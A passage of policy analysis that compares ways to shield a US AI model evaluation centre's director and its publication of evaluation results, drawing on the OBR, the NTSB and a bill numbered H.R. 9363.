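Neither design stops people from resigning under pressure. Some reports said the White House had asked Burns to resign. Richard Hughes resigned as the OBR's chair in December 2025 after his office accidentally released its Budget forecast early, and no committee had to vote on his departure. H.R. 9363 would not have helped Burns, since it only requires the director to be qualified.

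### The halt in publication

If the NTSB's duty to publish had applied to each completed evaluation, the reported order of June 2026 would have been unlawful for any result that was not secret. Chris Fall could have cited the duty when officials told him to stop, and it would have applied equally to Arvind Raman after him. However, the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and officials who disliked an evaluation could have called it unfinished for just as long.

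The OBR must produce forecasts at least twice each financial year, so anyone would notice a missing one. A similar duty on the US centre would have made its silence after July obvious, but officials could still have left an awkward model out of a general report. Congress could require the centre to publish each evaluation by a deadline and to list any it withheld.

Neither duty would override secrecy laws. Once the government moved cyber testing into a classified process, many results for American models would probably have stayed secret under any design.

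Protection from removal would not have been enough on its own. Fall was still director when the halt began, and a secure job would have allowed him to resist the order but not required him to. After he left, his protection would not have helped an acting director. A board would have handled the vacancy better, since the NTSB can still act with three of its five members. Control over its own budget request would have let the centre tell Congress what it needed, but would not have prevented the removal or the halt.

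Under H.R. 9363, Fall could have chosen to publish, and the commerce secretary could have dismissed him for it. Changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, with exceptions for classified material and company secrets, would protect the centre's reports better than giving its director a fixed term. That protection also would not depend on how the courts rule on the director's removal.
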